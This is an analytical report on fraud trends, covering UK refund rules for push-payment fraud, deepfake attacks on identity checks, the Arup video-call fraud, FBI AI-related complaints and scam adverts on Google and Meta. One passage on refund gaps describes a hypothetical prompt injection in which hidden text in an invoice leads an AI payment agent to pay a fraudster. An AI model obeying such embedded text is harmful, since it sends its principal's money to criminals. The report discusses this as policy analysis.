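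Differences in banks' checks explain the pattern of losses better than generated content does. Losses rose where banks have no good check and fell where they have one. If generated content were the main cause, the scams that depend most on imitating someone's writing or voice should have grown fastest, since language models and voice clones can imitate a chief executive. Instead, those scams shrank, and the ones that grew rely on fake shops, fake returns and long conversations.

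AI may still have contributed. A criminal who can no longer profit from fake invoices may move to fake investments, and easily made images, translations and automated replies help criminals run more of those at once. The translation and reply software shown at Black Hat in 2026 is better suited to a romance scam, which takes months of messages, than to a one-line request from someone posing as the boss. AI could therefore have enlarged the scams that grew, while better checks hid its effect on those that shrank.

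The timing of the losses doesn't clearly point to AI either. APP losses fell by 5% in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. The jump in the second half of 2025 followed no obvious change in the tools, which had been improving steadily. But banks record a loss when they confirm the fraud, and an investor may take a year or more to realise that the fund doesn't exist. Some of the investment losses in the 2025 figures come from scams that began in 2023 or 2024, so any effect of AI would probably show up late in the data.

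Scam attempts seem to have grown much faster than confirmed cases. BioCatch's data from nine British financial institutions, covering more than 100 million accounts, recorded 62% more scam attempts in 2025 than in 2024. Phishing attempts rose by 140% and fraud with stolen devices by 112%, while older methods such as malware declined. Confirmed APP cases across UK Finance's members rose by only 7%. If the two counts are comparable, each attempt was about a third less likely to succeed than a year earlier, and banks stopped most of the additional attempts. They may not be comparable, since UK Finance has many more members than the nine institutions in BioCatch's data, and BioCatch decides what counts as an attempt. BioCatch also sells the software that detects these attempts.

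Britain's national reporting service, Report Fraud, collects mentions of AI. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary by Arzu Abbasova for the London security think tank RUSI, cites a 370% increase in 2025–26 in reports that identified AI as an enabler. The percentage is hard to interpret without the number of reports it started from. People have also become much more likely to suspect AI, a problem that also affects AI-tagged complaints in the United States.

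Singapore is a useful comparison because criminals there can use the same AI models. Chua (2026) reports in *Over $410m lost to scams in first half of 2026* that scam losses there fell to S$410.6 million from more than S$500 million a year earlier, though eight in ten victims still sent the money themselves. However much AI helps scammers, it hasn't raised losses everywhere.

The refund rules have also changed, and victims who expect a refund have more reason to report a scam. This could have inflated the number of purchase scams in particular, since many people would not bother to report losing £80 if they had no hope of getting it back. But the refund rule took effect in October 2024, and APP cases in the first half of 2025 were 8% lower than a year earlier. The law firm Burges Salmon notes that eligible claims also fell over the year to September 2025. If the rule did increase reporting,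 the increase took most of a year to appear.

### The refund rule

The law requires banks to refund unauthorised payments promptly, because the customer never consented to them. Victims of authorised push payment (APP) fraud approve the payment themselves, and until 2024 their refunds depended largely on a voluntary code that some banks had signed.

Since October 2024 the Payment Systems Regulator has required banks and payment firms to reimburse victims who were persuaded to send money to fraudsters. The rule covers individuals, charities and very small businesses that send money between British accounts by Faster Payments, the instant transfer system most people use, or CHAPS, which handles large same-day transfers. Victims have 13 months to claim and can recover up to £85,000, but the bank can refuse if they were grossly negligent. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally,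 so a bank that lets money mules open accounts now pays half the reimbursement when those accounts receive the money.

In the rule's first year, victims recovered 88% of the losses it covered. Banks rejected only 3% of claims on grounds of negligence, according to Burges Salmon. Victims got back 61% of all losses, covered or not, in 2025 and 65% in the first half of 2026. The rule changed this overall share little, because banks had already returned 62% in 2023 under the voluntary arrangements. It made a larger difference to purchase scams, where the share returned rose from 62% in 2024 to 78% in 2025.

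Victims lost £222 million after refunds in 2025, less than in 2020 (£246 million) or 2021 (£325 million) but more than in 2023 (£172 million). For customers, the combination of detection and refunds therefore looks better than it did during the pandemic. The criminals kept most of the money in either case. UK Finance says of reimbursement that "it is not stopping the fraud", and the loss figures support this.

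In principle the rule should improve detection, because a bank that has to refund an APP loss gains as much from preventing it as from preventing card theft. It could also make customers less careful. The low rejection rate doesn't show whether it has, since most victims may have taken reasonable care, or gross negligence may just be hard to prove.

Criminals have an incentive to steer victims towards payments that the rule doesn't cover. Which? points to international transfers, where APP losses rose by 40% to £69.6 million in 2025, and to transfers between accounts at the same bank, which nearly quadrupled in number. These two routes account for about a quarter of the increase in APP losses that year. Most of the rest went through Faster Payments, so displacement explains some of the rise but not most of it.

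A newer gap in the refund rules concerns payments that software makes on a customer's behalf. Abbasova imagines a small business that lets an AI agent settle invoices below £1,000. A fraudster hides text in an invoice telling the agent to use new bank details, and the agent pays the fraudster. The bank can argue that the owner authorised the payment by giving the agent that power, which would rule out the refund for unauthorised fraud. The APP rule may not help either, because it covers payments made when a criminal deceives a consumer, and it isn't clear that deceiving the consumer's software counts. Shopping assistants already expose people to a simpler version of the problem. After the shoe retailer Russell & Bromley closed its website in 2026, fraudsters set up imitations, and ChatGPT included some of them in its answers to shoppers.

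### The banks against the platforms

Banks complain that they are the only industry that has to refund victims, although most scams begin somewhere else. In 2025, 66% of APP cases started online and 17% by telephone or text message. UK Finance's *Half Year Fraud Report 2025* (2025) argues that criminals have often been in contact with the victim on social media, where the bank can't see them, long before the payment. UK Finance wants marketplaces to verify sellers and keep payments on their own sites, and technology and telecoms firms to help pay for fraud prevention. It also wants Ofcom, the communications regulator, to put tougher duties on platforms that carry risky advertising.

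The platforms have said little publicly about these figures. Seers reports in *Britain's banks see fraud cases spike after refund rules take effect* that Meta did not immediately reply when Reuters asked about them in June 2026. A spokesperson for the Payment Systems Regulator told Reuters that technology firms should do more, but banks and telecoms providers "must also play their part".

The banks' case is still open to reasonable objections. The 66% is a share of cases, most of them small purchase scams. By value, online sources accounted for 32% of losses in 2025 and telecoms for 28%. The figures also depend on where victims think the scam began, and UK Finance doesn't check individual cases. The share of losses with no known origin rose from 4% in 2022 to 24% in 2025, which makes any trend in the other categories unreliable. However a scam begins, the transferred money has to arrive in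 an account that a bank or payment firm opened.

When UK Finance and a large platform tried combining their intelligence, the platform detected 30% more fraudulent adverts. A platform that paid part of the refunds would have a stronger reason to share intelligence routinely. The size of its share is harder to justify, because a quarter of the losses in the data have no known source.

Britain is still the only country that makes banks refund APP fraud in general, according to Reuters. American banks generally have to refund electronic transfers that a thief makes, but not ones that a customer was tricked into making. Scams are a growing part of the problem in America too, as the title of PYMNTS's *Scams Gain 10 Percentage Points in Share of Fraud Dollars* (2026) indicates. PYMNTS's *Scams Capture 22.4% of Fraud Dollars as Banks Adjust Defenses* (2026) advises banks to look harder at payments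 that arrive with a valid login or the customer's approval. APP fraud made up 48% of British losses in the first half of 2026, though the two countries' definitions probably differ.

Banks in Ireland and the rest of the euro area have had to check the recipient's name since October 2025, about five years after Britain's largest banks began doing so. Judging by Britain's experience, these checks should reduce redirected payments but do little about fake investments. In November 2025, European Union negotiators went further than Britain on who pays for fraud, agreeing that an online platform should be liable to the banks that refund victims if it leaves fraudulent content up after a warning.

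## Cloned voices, faked faces and identity checks

Money mules need accounts, and many banks now open them without meeting the customer in person. A new customer has no spending history or phone that the bank recognises, so the decision rests largely on images and audio the customer sends, both of which generated content can imitate. Employees and relatives face the same problem when someone who looks or sounds familiar asks them for money.

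### How a remote identity check works

A customer who opens an account on a phone usually starts by photographing a passport, driving licence or identity card. Software reads the text, compares the layout and typefaces with genuine documents from that country, and recalculates the check digits, which a fixed formula derives from the other characters in a passport's printed code. These checks assume that the photograph shows a real object and that forging one takes skill. But an image generator can produce a photograph of a document that has never existed, and a forger can calculate valid check digits because the formula is public. Modern passports also contain a chip with data that the issuing country has signed cryptographically. A phone can read the chip and verify the signature, which a picture cannot imitate, but attackers can avoid this check if the bank also accepts documents without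 chips.

The customer then takes a selfie. Face-matching software converts the selfie and the portrait on the document into two long lists of numbers, and accepts the pair if the lists are similar enough to pass a threshold. The software is designed so that pictures of the same person give similar lists. This check assumes that only the document's owner can supply a fresh picture of that face. A face-swapping program, which puts one person's face onto a video of another, needs little more than a photograph of the victim, and better swaps get higher similarity scores.

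A liveness test is meant to rule out a printed photograph or a replayed video. Some tests require the customer to turn their head or read out random digits. Others check for the flat texture of paper or the glare of a screen, or flash colours from the phone and measure how the face reflects them. These tests are designed for attackers who have only material made in advance, which can't react. A live face swap follows the attacker's movements, so when the attacker turns, the victim's face turns too.

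Some banks also recognise customers by voice over the phone. The software compares the caller with an earlier recording, on the assumption that nobody else can produce the customer's voice. Voice cloning makes that assumption false, but a criminal with a cloned voice still needs the customer's account details and must avoid raising suspicion in other ways. That may help explain why British telephone banking losses were at a record low in 2025.

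Criminals were using face swaps against lenders before ChatGPT existed. The Hong Kong Government's *Combating frauds involving deepfake*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, describes a gang that police suspected of stealing identities and using a face-swapping program to apply for online loans between September 2022 and July 2023. Police arrested nine people. The loans came to HK$200,000, about $26,000, so the method worked but made the gang little money.

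### Checking the camera as well as the face

An attacker can hold a fake up to the camera, on paper, on a screen or as a mask. They can also bypass the camera and feed generated video straight into the app, using a phone with a modified operating system or software that imitates a camera. This second method, called an injection attack, avoids the paper texture and screen glare that many liveness checks look for. The main international standard for testing these checks, ISO/IEC 30107-3, covers only fakes presented to the camera, so a product that passes may still be easy to fool with injected video.

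The best response is to check the device that captured the picture. Modern phones have secure hardware that can sign a statement that the phone is genuine and the app is unaltered. The bank's server verifies the signature, much as it does with a passkey. It can also look for virtual cameras, software that imitates a phone, and one device that keeps appearing under different names. Better image generation doesn't help an attacker pass any of these checks. But a web browser on a laptop provides much less evidence about its camera, and a bank may not want to turn away customers with old phones.

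Device checks also limit how often an attacker can try. Suppose a liveness test wrongly accepts 2% of fakes. An attacker with 50 stolen identities would have a 64% chance of opening at least one account (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). If the bank blocks a phone after three different faces have failed on it, the attacker would need 17 phones to try all 50, or a way to make one phone look like 17.

### How well detectors work

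Companies also sell software that judges whether a recording is synthetic. The World Economic Forum's *Why detecting dangerous AI is key to keeping trust alive* (2025) reports that the accuracy of leading automatic detectors drops by 45–50% on real-world deepfakes (synthetic recordings of real people) compared with laboratory ones. People identify deepfakes correctly 55–60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

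The drop could be in percentage points or a proportion of the original score, but it makes little difference. A detector that was right 95% of the time in the laboratory would now be right 45–50% of the time on the first reading and 48–52% on the second. On a test with equal numbers of real and fake recordings, random guessing would do about as well. The figure is a summary of other people's research, so a bank can't use it to predict how a particular product would perform.

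Detectors probably fail in this way because they learn the traces that certain generators leave, such as a faint boundary around a swapped face or odd high frequencies in a cloned voice, and a new generator leaves different traces. The same problem probably explains why SecureNet recognised phishing written by Llama but missed most of what DeepSeek wrote. Video calls and telephone lines also compress the signal, and an ordinary telephone line discards most of the high frequencies.

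A useful test would therefore use generators released after the detector was trained, send the recordings through real phone and video services, and report the share of fakes caught at a fixed false-positive rate. False positives matter because fakes are rare. If a company holds 10,000 video calls a month and one is fake, a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 2% of genuine calls will raise about 200 false alarms and at most one correct one, so employees would soon learn to ignore it.

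Liveness tests are more likely to work than detectors on ordinary calls, because a bank can choose the challenge, the app and the timing, whereas someone in a video meeting has only the picture and sound to judge by.

### The Arup fraud

In mid-January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. According to the South China Morning Post, it said the company had to carry out a secret transaction. Fortune (2024) reports that the employee was suspicious at first but then joined a video conference with people who appeared to be the finance chief and other colleagues. Over the following days he made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million ($25.6 million) to five local bank accounts.

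Police believe the fraudsters made the video in advance from public recordings of the executive they imitated. According to the Hong Kong Government's account, which doesn't name Arup, the employee and the fraudsters never interacted during the meeting. The fraudsters gave their instructions, made an excuse to end the call and sent the remaining orders by instant message, so the fake video only had to overcome the employee's doubts once.

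None of Arup's computer systems failed in the deepfake fraud, and the bank saw an authorised employee making payments. In the World Economic Forum's *This engineering firm was hit by a deepfake fraud*, Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, calls it "technology-enhanced social engineering" rather than a cyberattack.

A call to the finance chief, on a number from Arup's own directory, would have stopped the fraud before the first transfer. The employee discovered the fraud when he eventually checked with head office in Britain. Fortune reports that a week passed between first contact and the start of the company's own inquiry. The money was gone by the time Hong Kong police received a report on 29 January, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024).

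The check has to be compulsory to work reliably. A story about a secret transaction gives an employee a reason not to ask anyone, and few people want to tell their finance chief that they suspect an impostor. If the rule covers every large payment to a new account, the employee can follow it without accusing anybody.

Hong Kong police also recommend asking the person on screen to turn their head or answer test questions. Either check would have exposed the Arup recording, because it couldn't respond, but both are less dependable against a live face swap operated by somebody who has researched the company. Calling back works equally well against recordings and live face swaps, because the employee doesn't have to judge the picture.

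The tactic continued after the case was publicised. In May 2024 a worker at another multinational in Hong Kong got a WhatsApp message from a supposed finance chief in Britain, spent nearly 30 minutes in a video meeting, and was told to transfer almost HK$4 million. Police again believe the fraudster played altered public videos.

These cases are still rare. The legislator who prompted the government's reply cited a study reporting a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in Hong Kong in early 2024. Police began keeping separate figures in 2023 and had received three cases by the end of May 2024, though they can count only the cases they know about.

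The largest fraud in Hong Kong in the first nine months of 2025 was a HK$145 million theft, according to The Standard's *HK police upgrade Scameter app with AI engine scam rankings*. Scammers used a deepfake to pose as the victim's acquaintance and redirect transfers of virtual assets. The case made up 2.6% of the HK$5.64 billion lost to fraud in the period. The total number of fraud cases was almost unchanged from a year earlier.

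### Calling back and waiting

Callbacks can fail too. The FBI's *2022 Internet Crime Report* describes victims who thought they had confirmed payment details with an estate agent or title company on a known telephone number, but later learned that criminals had spoofed it. The FBI still recommends calling directly, using a number the company has already verified rather than one from the email. An incoming call is weak evidence of who is calling, because a fraudster can make almost any number appear on the victim's screen.

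A criminal can also take over a real mobile number through a SIM swap, by persuading or tricking the phone company into moving the number to a new SIM card. The criminal then receives the calls and texted codes sent to that number. A SIM swap doesn't affect a company switchboard or an internal directory call, so a firm is safer ringing the office than the finance chief's mobile.

Delaying large payments to new recipients is another common defence. It helps most when a second person who wasn't on the call has to confirm the payment independently. The Arup employee believed the story for about a week, so a 24-hour hold would probably have made no difference unless someone else had used the time to check.

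A delay also gives banks time to compare information. In March 2025 an elderly person in Missouri who was buying a property followed emailed instructions and sent more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. The FBI's recovery team asked the bank to freeze it. In April a city government office in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank queried the payment and the sending bank recalled it. This worked without anyone recognising a fake email, but only after the Missouri victim had lost money.

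The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* includes that rescue as an example. In 2025 the team tried to freeze $1.16 billion and succeeded with $679 million, or 58%. The 2022 rate was 73%, but it covered only BEC payments between American accounts, while the 2025 rate also covers international transfers and other frauds. The fall therefore doesn't establish that recovery has become harder.

### Britain's identity fraud figures

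Members of Cifas, the British fraud-prevention organisation, record suspected frauds in a shared database. Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026) counts more than 220,000 cases in the first half of 2026, the most for the first half of any year. Identity fraud, in which a criminal uses somebody else's personal details, rose by 9% to nearly 130,000 cases. Criminals targeted bank accounts and plastic cards in 68% of these cases.

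The rise looks smaller over a longer period. Members recorded over 214,000 cases in the first half of 2024, including over 127,000 identity frauds, according to Which?'s *ID fraud is on the rise*. For the first half of 2025, RegTech Analyst's *AI drives record surge in UK identity fraud cases* gives over 217,000 cases, including over 118,000 identity frauds. Total cases have therefore grown by only about 1% a year since 2024, and identity fraud in 2026 was about 2% higher than two years earlier. The big increase, of 15%, came between the first halves of 2023 and 2024.

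The half-year record is also lower than the total for the second half of 2025. Cifas' *Fraudscape 2026* (2026) gives more than 444,000 cases for the whole year, which leaves about 227,000 for July to December. Identity fraud fell by 3% in 2025, which Cifas attributes to criminals moving towards taking over existing accounts.

*UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that "false identity" cases fell by 35%, while cases of impersonation that used a victim's real address rose by 12%. The fall is the opposite of what we would expect if generated documents and faces were getting invented customers through identity checks on a large scale. Cifas nevertheless warns of growing concern about synthetic identities and digitally altered documents. The figures and the warning could both be right, because a bank can't report an invented customer whom it still believes to be real.

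Unauthorised SIM swaps grew fastest, rising by 402% to 4,109 cases, about a tenth of all account takeovers. A criminal with stolen personal details can carry one out by talking convincingly to a phone company, with or without a cloned voice. Cases linked to money mules rose by 69%, but part of the rise came from better detection and a new reporting category that Cifas introduced in 2025.

Cifas members found and filed these cases, which include attempts they stopped. Cifas doesn't publish how many fake applicants got through, the figure needed to judge the checks.

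### The FBI's first count of AI-related crime

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects reports from the public, mostly in the United States. In 2025 it counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time, according to the trade news site PPC Land. It received 22,364 of them (2.2% of all complaints), with reported losses of $893 million (4.3% of the $20.9 billion total).

A complaint gets the AI label if it mentions artificial intelligence, whether or not the FBI has established that the criminal used it. Because the label depends on the victim noticing AI, the total is almost certainly an undercount of unknown size. The label could also cover some frauds without generated content, such as a fake investment platform that promises profits from an "AI trading bot". That matters because investment scams account for 71% of the AI-related losses.

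| Type of fraud | All losses, 2025 | Losses with the AI label | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649m | $632m | 7.3% |
| Employment | $363m | $12.6m | 3.5% |
| Romance and confidence | $929m | $19.0m | 2.0% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047m | $30.3m | 1.0% |
| Tech support | $2,135m | $19.5m | 0.9% |
| Government impersonation | $798m | $7.1m | 0.9% |

The FBI takes the small share in investment fraud as evidence that many victims don't realise AI was involved. That is plausible, but the share would also be small if AI played a small part. The frauds that depend most on posing as a particular person or office have some of the lowest shares in the table. Criminals may rarely need a clone for these frauds, or good clones may go unnoticed.

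Victims lost just over $5 million to distress scams, in which a caller sounds like a relative in trouble, according to the FBI's AI figures. That is small relative to public worry about these scams, but shame and confusion may keep many victims from reporting them.

Financial losses can be a poor measure of the harm from employment fraud. Some applicants for remote jobs use a false voice or face in the video interview, often to gain access to the employer's network, and any damage they do there may never be recorded as a loss to employment fraud. The FBI describes interviews in which the lips didn't match the speech or a cough had no visible movement. Employers who rely on such glitches will miss applicants with better software.

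### Losses before and after ChatGPT

The FBI's yearly totals avoid the problem of identifying AI, because they include every reported loss. The table lists BEC separately.

| Year | All reported losses | Change | BEC losses | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2bn | +20% | $1.87bn | n/a |
| 2021 | $6.9bn | +64% | $2.40bn | +28% |
| 2022 | $10.3bn | +49% | $2.74bn | +14% |
| 2023 | $12.5bn | +21% | $2.95bn | +7% |
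| 2024 | $16.6bn | +33% | $2.77bn | −6% |
| 2025 | $20.9bn | +26% | $3.05bn | +10% |

The average yearly growth over *n* years is

growth = (last total / first total)^(1/n) − 1

Growth averaged about 57% a year from 2020 to 2022 ((10.3 / 4.2)^(1/2) − 1) and about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025 ((20.9 / 10.3)^(1/3) − 1). Nearly all of the faster growth came before ChatGPT's release.

The trend in losses does not show whether AI added to them, because the answer depends on which years serve as the baseline. Losses grew by about 25% a year between 2018 and 2020, from $2.7 billion to $4.2 billion. If that rate had resumed after 2022, losses would have reached about $20 billion in 2025, almost $1 billion less than the actual figure. If the 2020 to 2022 rate had continued, they would have reached about $40 billion, nearly $20 billion more than the actual figure.

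Losses to investment fraud, much of it involving cryptocurrency, grew unusually fast in 2021 and 2022, from $336 million in 2020 to $3.3 billion in 2022. Without investment fraud, total losses grew by about 35% a year in those two years and about 20% a year afterwards, so growth still slowed. But any effect of AI on investment fraud would probably appear late, as in the British figures.

Most of the growth came from larger losses per complaint. Between 2020 and 2025, the number of complaints rose by 27%, while the average loss rose from about $5,300 to $20,700. Cheap automated messages would be expected to bring in many more victims, but complaints rose only modestly. The figures are more consistent with criminals taking larger sums from each victim, though people who lose a lot may also have become more likely to report it.

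Judged by the harm that gets through, Americans are clearly worse off. Reported losses in 2025 were double those of 2022 and five times those of 2020, far more than population growth or inflation can explain. These totals don't show how much of the rise, if any, is due to weaker defences rather than more attacks, cryptocurrency or a greater willingness to report losses.

Business email compromise (BEC) is a better check on AI's effect because it depends heavily on convincing emails and calls, and a company can defend itself by calling back to confirm a request. BEC losses grew by about 21% a year from 2020 to 2022, but by less than 4% a year from 2022 to 2025, roughly in line with inflation. The average loss fell slightly, from about $126,000 in 2022 to $123,000 in 2025. British cases of CEO fraud, the closest equivalent, fell to a record low over the same period.

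Business email compromise (BEC) complaints give some cause for concern. They stayed near 21,500 in 2023 and 2024, then rose 16% to 24,768 in 2025. Only 135 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, but their average loss was $224,000, nearly twice the usual amount. This may be because criminals save their most elaborate fakes for the richest targets, or because companies that lose more investigate harder and are more likely to discover that a voice was cloned.

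## Scam advertisements on Google and Meta

About two-thirds of British APP fraud cases start online, where criminals can reach strangers by buying adverts. Google and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, filter adverts much as email providers filter messages. But unlike spammers, fraudulent advertisers pay the company that filters them, so Google and Meta lose revenue whenever they stop one.

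### How an advert gets approved

Most of what outsiders know about Meta's process comes from internal documents that Reuters reported on in November and December 2025. The articles are available on the Pulitzer Prizes page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. The main account of Google's process is the company's own, *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them*.

**Advertiser verification** is the first check, if the company requires it. Advertisers prove who they are, typically with an official document, before their adverts run. Google announced in 2020 that it would gradually require this of all advertisers, and said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of them. When the Reuters articles appeared, Meta required verification only for political adverts and where the law demanded it. Other advertisers needed only a user account, which takes an email address or phone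 number, a name and a birthdate. Someone Meta had banned could sign up again under another name.

**Automated checks** cover an advert's words, its picture or video, and its landing page, the website that opens when somebody clicks. Google's older software searched for keywords, while its Gemini models are designed to identify an advert's purpose. The landing page is hard to check because the advertiser controls it and can show a harmless page to the reviewer and a fraudulent one to everybody else. Propellerfish, a consultancy Meta hired to study its Chinese business, found Chinese firms selling tools that make fraudulent adverts look innocuous.

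Google also considers an account's history, including payments, the age of the web domain and patterns of activity, according to PPC Land. A new account is itself a strong warning sign. In 2022 Meta staff found that 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products.

**A risk score** combines these signals into an estimated chance that the advertiser is a fraudster. Meta bans an advertiser when the estimate reaches 95%. Meta sells each advertising slot by auction, and a likely scammer below that threshold has to pay more to win. This "penalty bid" should reduce the number of people who see the adverts, but Meta also earns more from each advert it still shows.

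Generated content weakens the checks on words and images, and Propellerfish found that advertisers also used AI to forge documents for verification. AI can't give a new account a long payment record, but a scammer can rent an account that already has one. Horwitz, one of the Reuters reporters, tried this in November 2025. He told three resellers that he meant to break Meta's rules, paid each $30 or less to sign up, and submitted adverts promising a 10% weekly return, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. Some of the accounts came from large Chinese agencies. When Meta's software flags those agencies' adverts, the adverts normally keep running until a person has reviewed them.

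The adverts began going live within 20 minutes and reached more than 20,000 people. Meta's AI tool offered ten new versions, with generated people of different ethnicities and lines such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" Scammers who advertise on Meta can therefore use its tool to generate content for their adverts.

### Google's enforcement figures

Google blocked or removed more than 8.3 billion adverts in 2025 and suspended 24.9 million advertiser accounts, according to its *2025 Ads Safety Report*. The Hacker News (2025) gives the totals for the two previous years.

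| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverts blocked or removed | 5.5bn | 5.1bn | 8.3bn |
| Adverts restricted | 6.9bn | 9.1bn | 4.8bn |
| Accounts suspended | 12.7m | 39.2m | 24.9m |

The marketing blog Knowledge About Digital Marketing (2025) reports that Google blocked 3.4 billion adverts and suspended 5.6 million accounts in 2021, and suspended 6.7 million accounts in 2022.

Google blocked 63% more adverts in 2025 than in 2024, but the number it restricted, meaning it showed them only to some users or in some places, fell by almost half. The combined total fell from 14.2 billion to 13.1 billion, so part of the rise in blocked adverts may be adverts that Google used to restrict. Scams also account for little of the rise. Google removed 415 million adverts for violations closely associated with scams in 2024 and 602 million in 2025, which is 187 million of the 3.2 billion increase.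 Adverts that broke legal requirements rose by about twice as much, from 280 million to 647 million.

Google's suspensions fell by 36% in 2025, and the company says it cut incorrect suspensions by 80%. If the 80% refers to the number of incorrect suspensions, their share of all suspensions fell by more than two-thirds, but Google doesn't give the original share. EMARKETER's *Google deploys Gemini to tighten ad enforcement while protecting legitimate advertisers* links the drop in wrongful suspensions to verification and to judging adverts in finer detail. Search Engine Land reports that some British and American advertisers have recently had adverts rejected in bulk and could find nothing wrong with them.

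Google also says that it stopped over 99% of the 8.3 billion adverts before anyone saw them. Its blog post describes this as over 99% of "policy-violating ads", but the figure covers only adverts that Google identified. Up to 83 million of those could still have run before Google removed them, and a single advert can appear thousands of times.

These counts of blocked items also rise when scammers submit more adverts, and the number of scams online seems to be growing quickly. *Online Scam Volumes Double to Overtake Phishing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the security firm Bolster AI detected 6.4 million scams between April and June 2026, twice as many as between July and September 2025.

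In 2024 Google permanently suspended more than 700,000 accounts for running adverts that impersonated public figures, a fraud that generated video makes easier, and user reports of such adverts fell by 90%. That fall is Google's most useful figure because, like Gmail's 35% fall in reported scams, it reflects what reached people.

### What Meta earned from scams

In late 2024 Meta staff projected that 10.1% of the year's revenue, about $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods, including illegal casinos and prohibited medical products. Staff also estimated that Meta earned about $7 billion a year from "higher risk" scam adverts, the ones with clear signs of fraud, and showed users 15 billion of them a day.

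The figures are consistent. Meta's revenue in 2024 was $164.5 billion, and 10.1% of that is $16.6 billion. A separate internal estimate of $3.5 billion every six months from scam adverts with higher legal risk matches the $7 billion a year. The 15 billion adverts a day must be showings rather than different adverts, since that is about five a day for each of three billion users. At $7 billion a year, Meta would have earned about $1.30 per thousand showings, a believable price for cheap advertising.

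Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that the 10.1% was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate adverts, but he declined to give a better number. The Media Leader's *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads* (2026) reports that Rima Amin, a security policy manager at Meta, gave an estimate a few months later at an advertising conference in London. She said that "real scams" might have produced 3–4% of revenue in 2024, which is between $4.9 billion and $6.6 billion. Meta's response therefore casts doubt on the $16 billion figure but comes close to confirming the $7 billion one.

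No comparable estimate exists for the years before ChatGPT, so the documents can't show how much generated content added to this revenue. They do show that Meta's defence was already weak in 2022, when staff wrote of a "lack of investment" in automated scam detection and the company classed scam adverts as a "low severity" problem.

Meta says matters have improved since. Stone told Reuters that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% over 18 months. *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (Markovic, 2026) quotes Stone as saying that Meta removed more than 159 million scam adverts in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. The 92% figure has the same weakness as Google's 99%.

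The drop in user reports is weaker evidence if users find reporting difficult. In December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily concluded that Meta had not given users adequate tools for reporting (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). American losses are also evidence against an improvement. Xcelcor's *What did the EU find about scam ads on Facebook and Instagram?* (2026) cites figures from the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, for reported losses to scams that began on social media. These losses rose eightfold, from $0.26 billion in 2020 to $2.1 billion in 2025, while all losses reported to the FBI rose fivefold. People lost more through Facebook than through any other platform. But the social media total also includes scams that began with a private message or an ordinary post.

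### Where to set the threshold

Any ban threshold trades one mistake against another. Let *p* be the estimated chance that an advertiser is a fraudster, *V* the amount victims lose if the advertiser stays, and *L* the loss to an honest advertiser whom the platform bans by mistake. A ban prevents more harm than it causes when

p × V > (1 − p) × L, or equivalently p > L / (L + V)

If banning an honest advertiser does as much harm as letting a fraudster carry on, the platform should ban anyone who is more likely than not to be a fraudster. A threshold of 95% minimises harm only if a mistaken ban does 19 times as much harm as letting a fraudster carry on. That seems unlikely for a typical small advertiser, who can appeal or advertise elsewhere, while a victim of investment fraud may lose their savings.

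A platform loses revenue from every advertiser it bans, fraudulent or not, and pays nothing towards victims' losses unless a court or regulator makes it. To take invented figures, suppose that 10,000 advertisers each pay a platform $1,000, that 508 of them are fraudsters who each take $5,000 from victims, and that an honest business loses $2,000 in sales if the platform bans it.

| Ban at | Fraudsters banned | Honest advertisers banned | Victims lose | Honest advertisers lose | Platform forgoes |
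|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98 | 2 | $2,050,000 | $4,000 | $100,000 |
| 80% | 186 | 14 | $1,610,000 | $28,000 | $200,000 |
| 50% | 316 | 84 | $960,000 | $168,000 | $400,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 95% to 50% saves victims about $1.1 million and costs honest advertisers $164,000. It also costs the platform $300,000, so a platform that considers only its own revenue will stay at 95%.

Better software may do little to change this, because it stops more fraud only when it pushes fraudsters' scores past the threshold for a ban. Suppose that 200 of these advertisers, 130 fraudsters and 70 honest businesses, all score 65%. Engineers then improve the model, which now clears 57 of the honest businesses and gives the other 143 advertisers a score of 91%. The model is far better at telling the two groups apart, but at a 95% threshold the platform still bans none of the fraudsters. At 90%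 it would ban all 130, along with 13 honest businesses.

Meta's other rules also limited action against suspicious advertisers. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted them could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. That is less than 4% of the $3.5 billion that Meta was earning from high-risk scam adverts every six months, and the limit also included revenue lost from honest adverts blocked in error. Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. A small advertiser could receive eight strikes for financial fraud before Meta blocked it, and some large ones could receive more than 500.

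Meta's written policy also doesn't cover some adverts that most people would call scams. Singapore's police sent Meta 146 examples in late 2024, and Meta's staff found that only 23% broke the rules. Even a perfect detector of rule-breaking would have let through the rest, which included adverts for fake concert tickets and job adverts from people posing as large technology companies.

Meta's experience with Chinese advertisers shows how much enforcement decisions matter. In 2024 the company calculated that about 19% of its $18 billion in Chinese advertising revenue came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team and let new Chinese agencies in again, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to 16%. Meta's detection software is unlikely to have become so much worse in a few months.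 Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

### Verification by law

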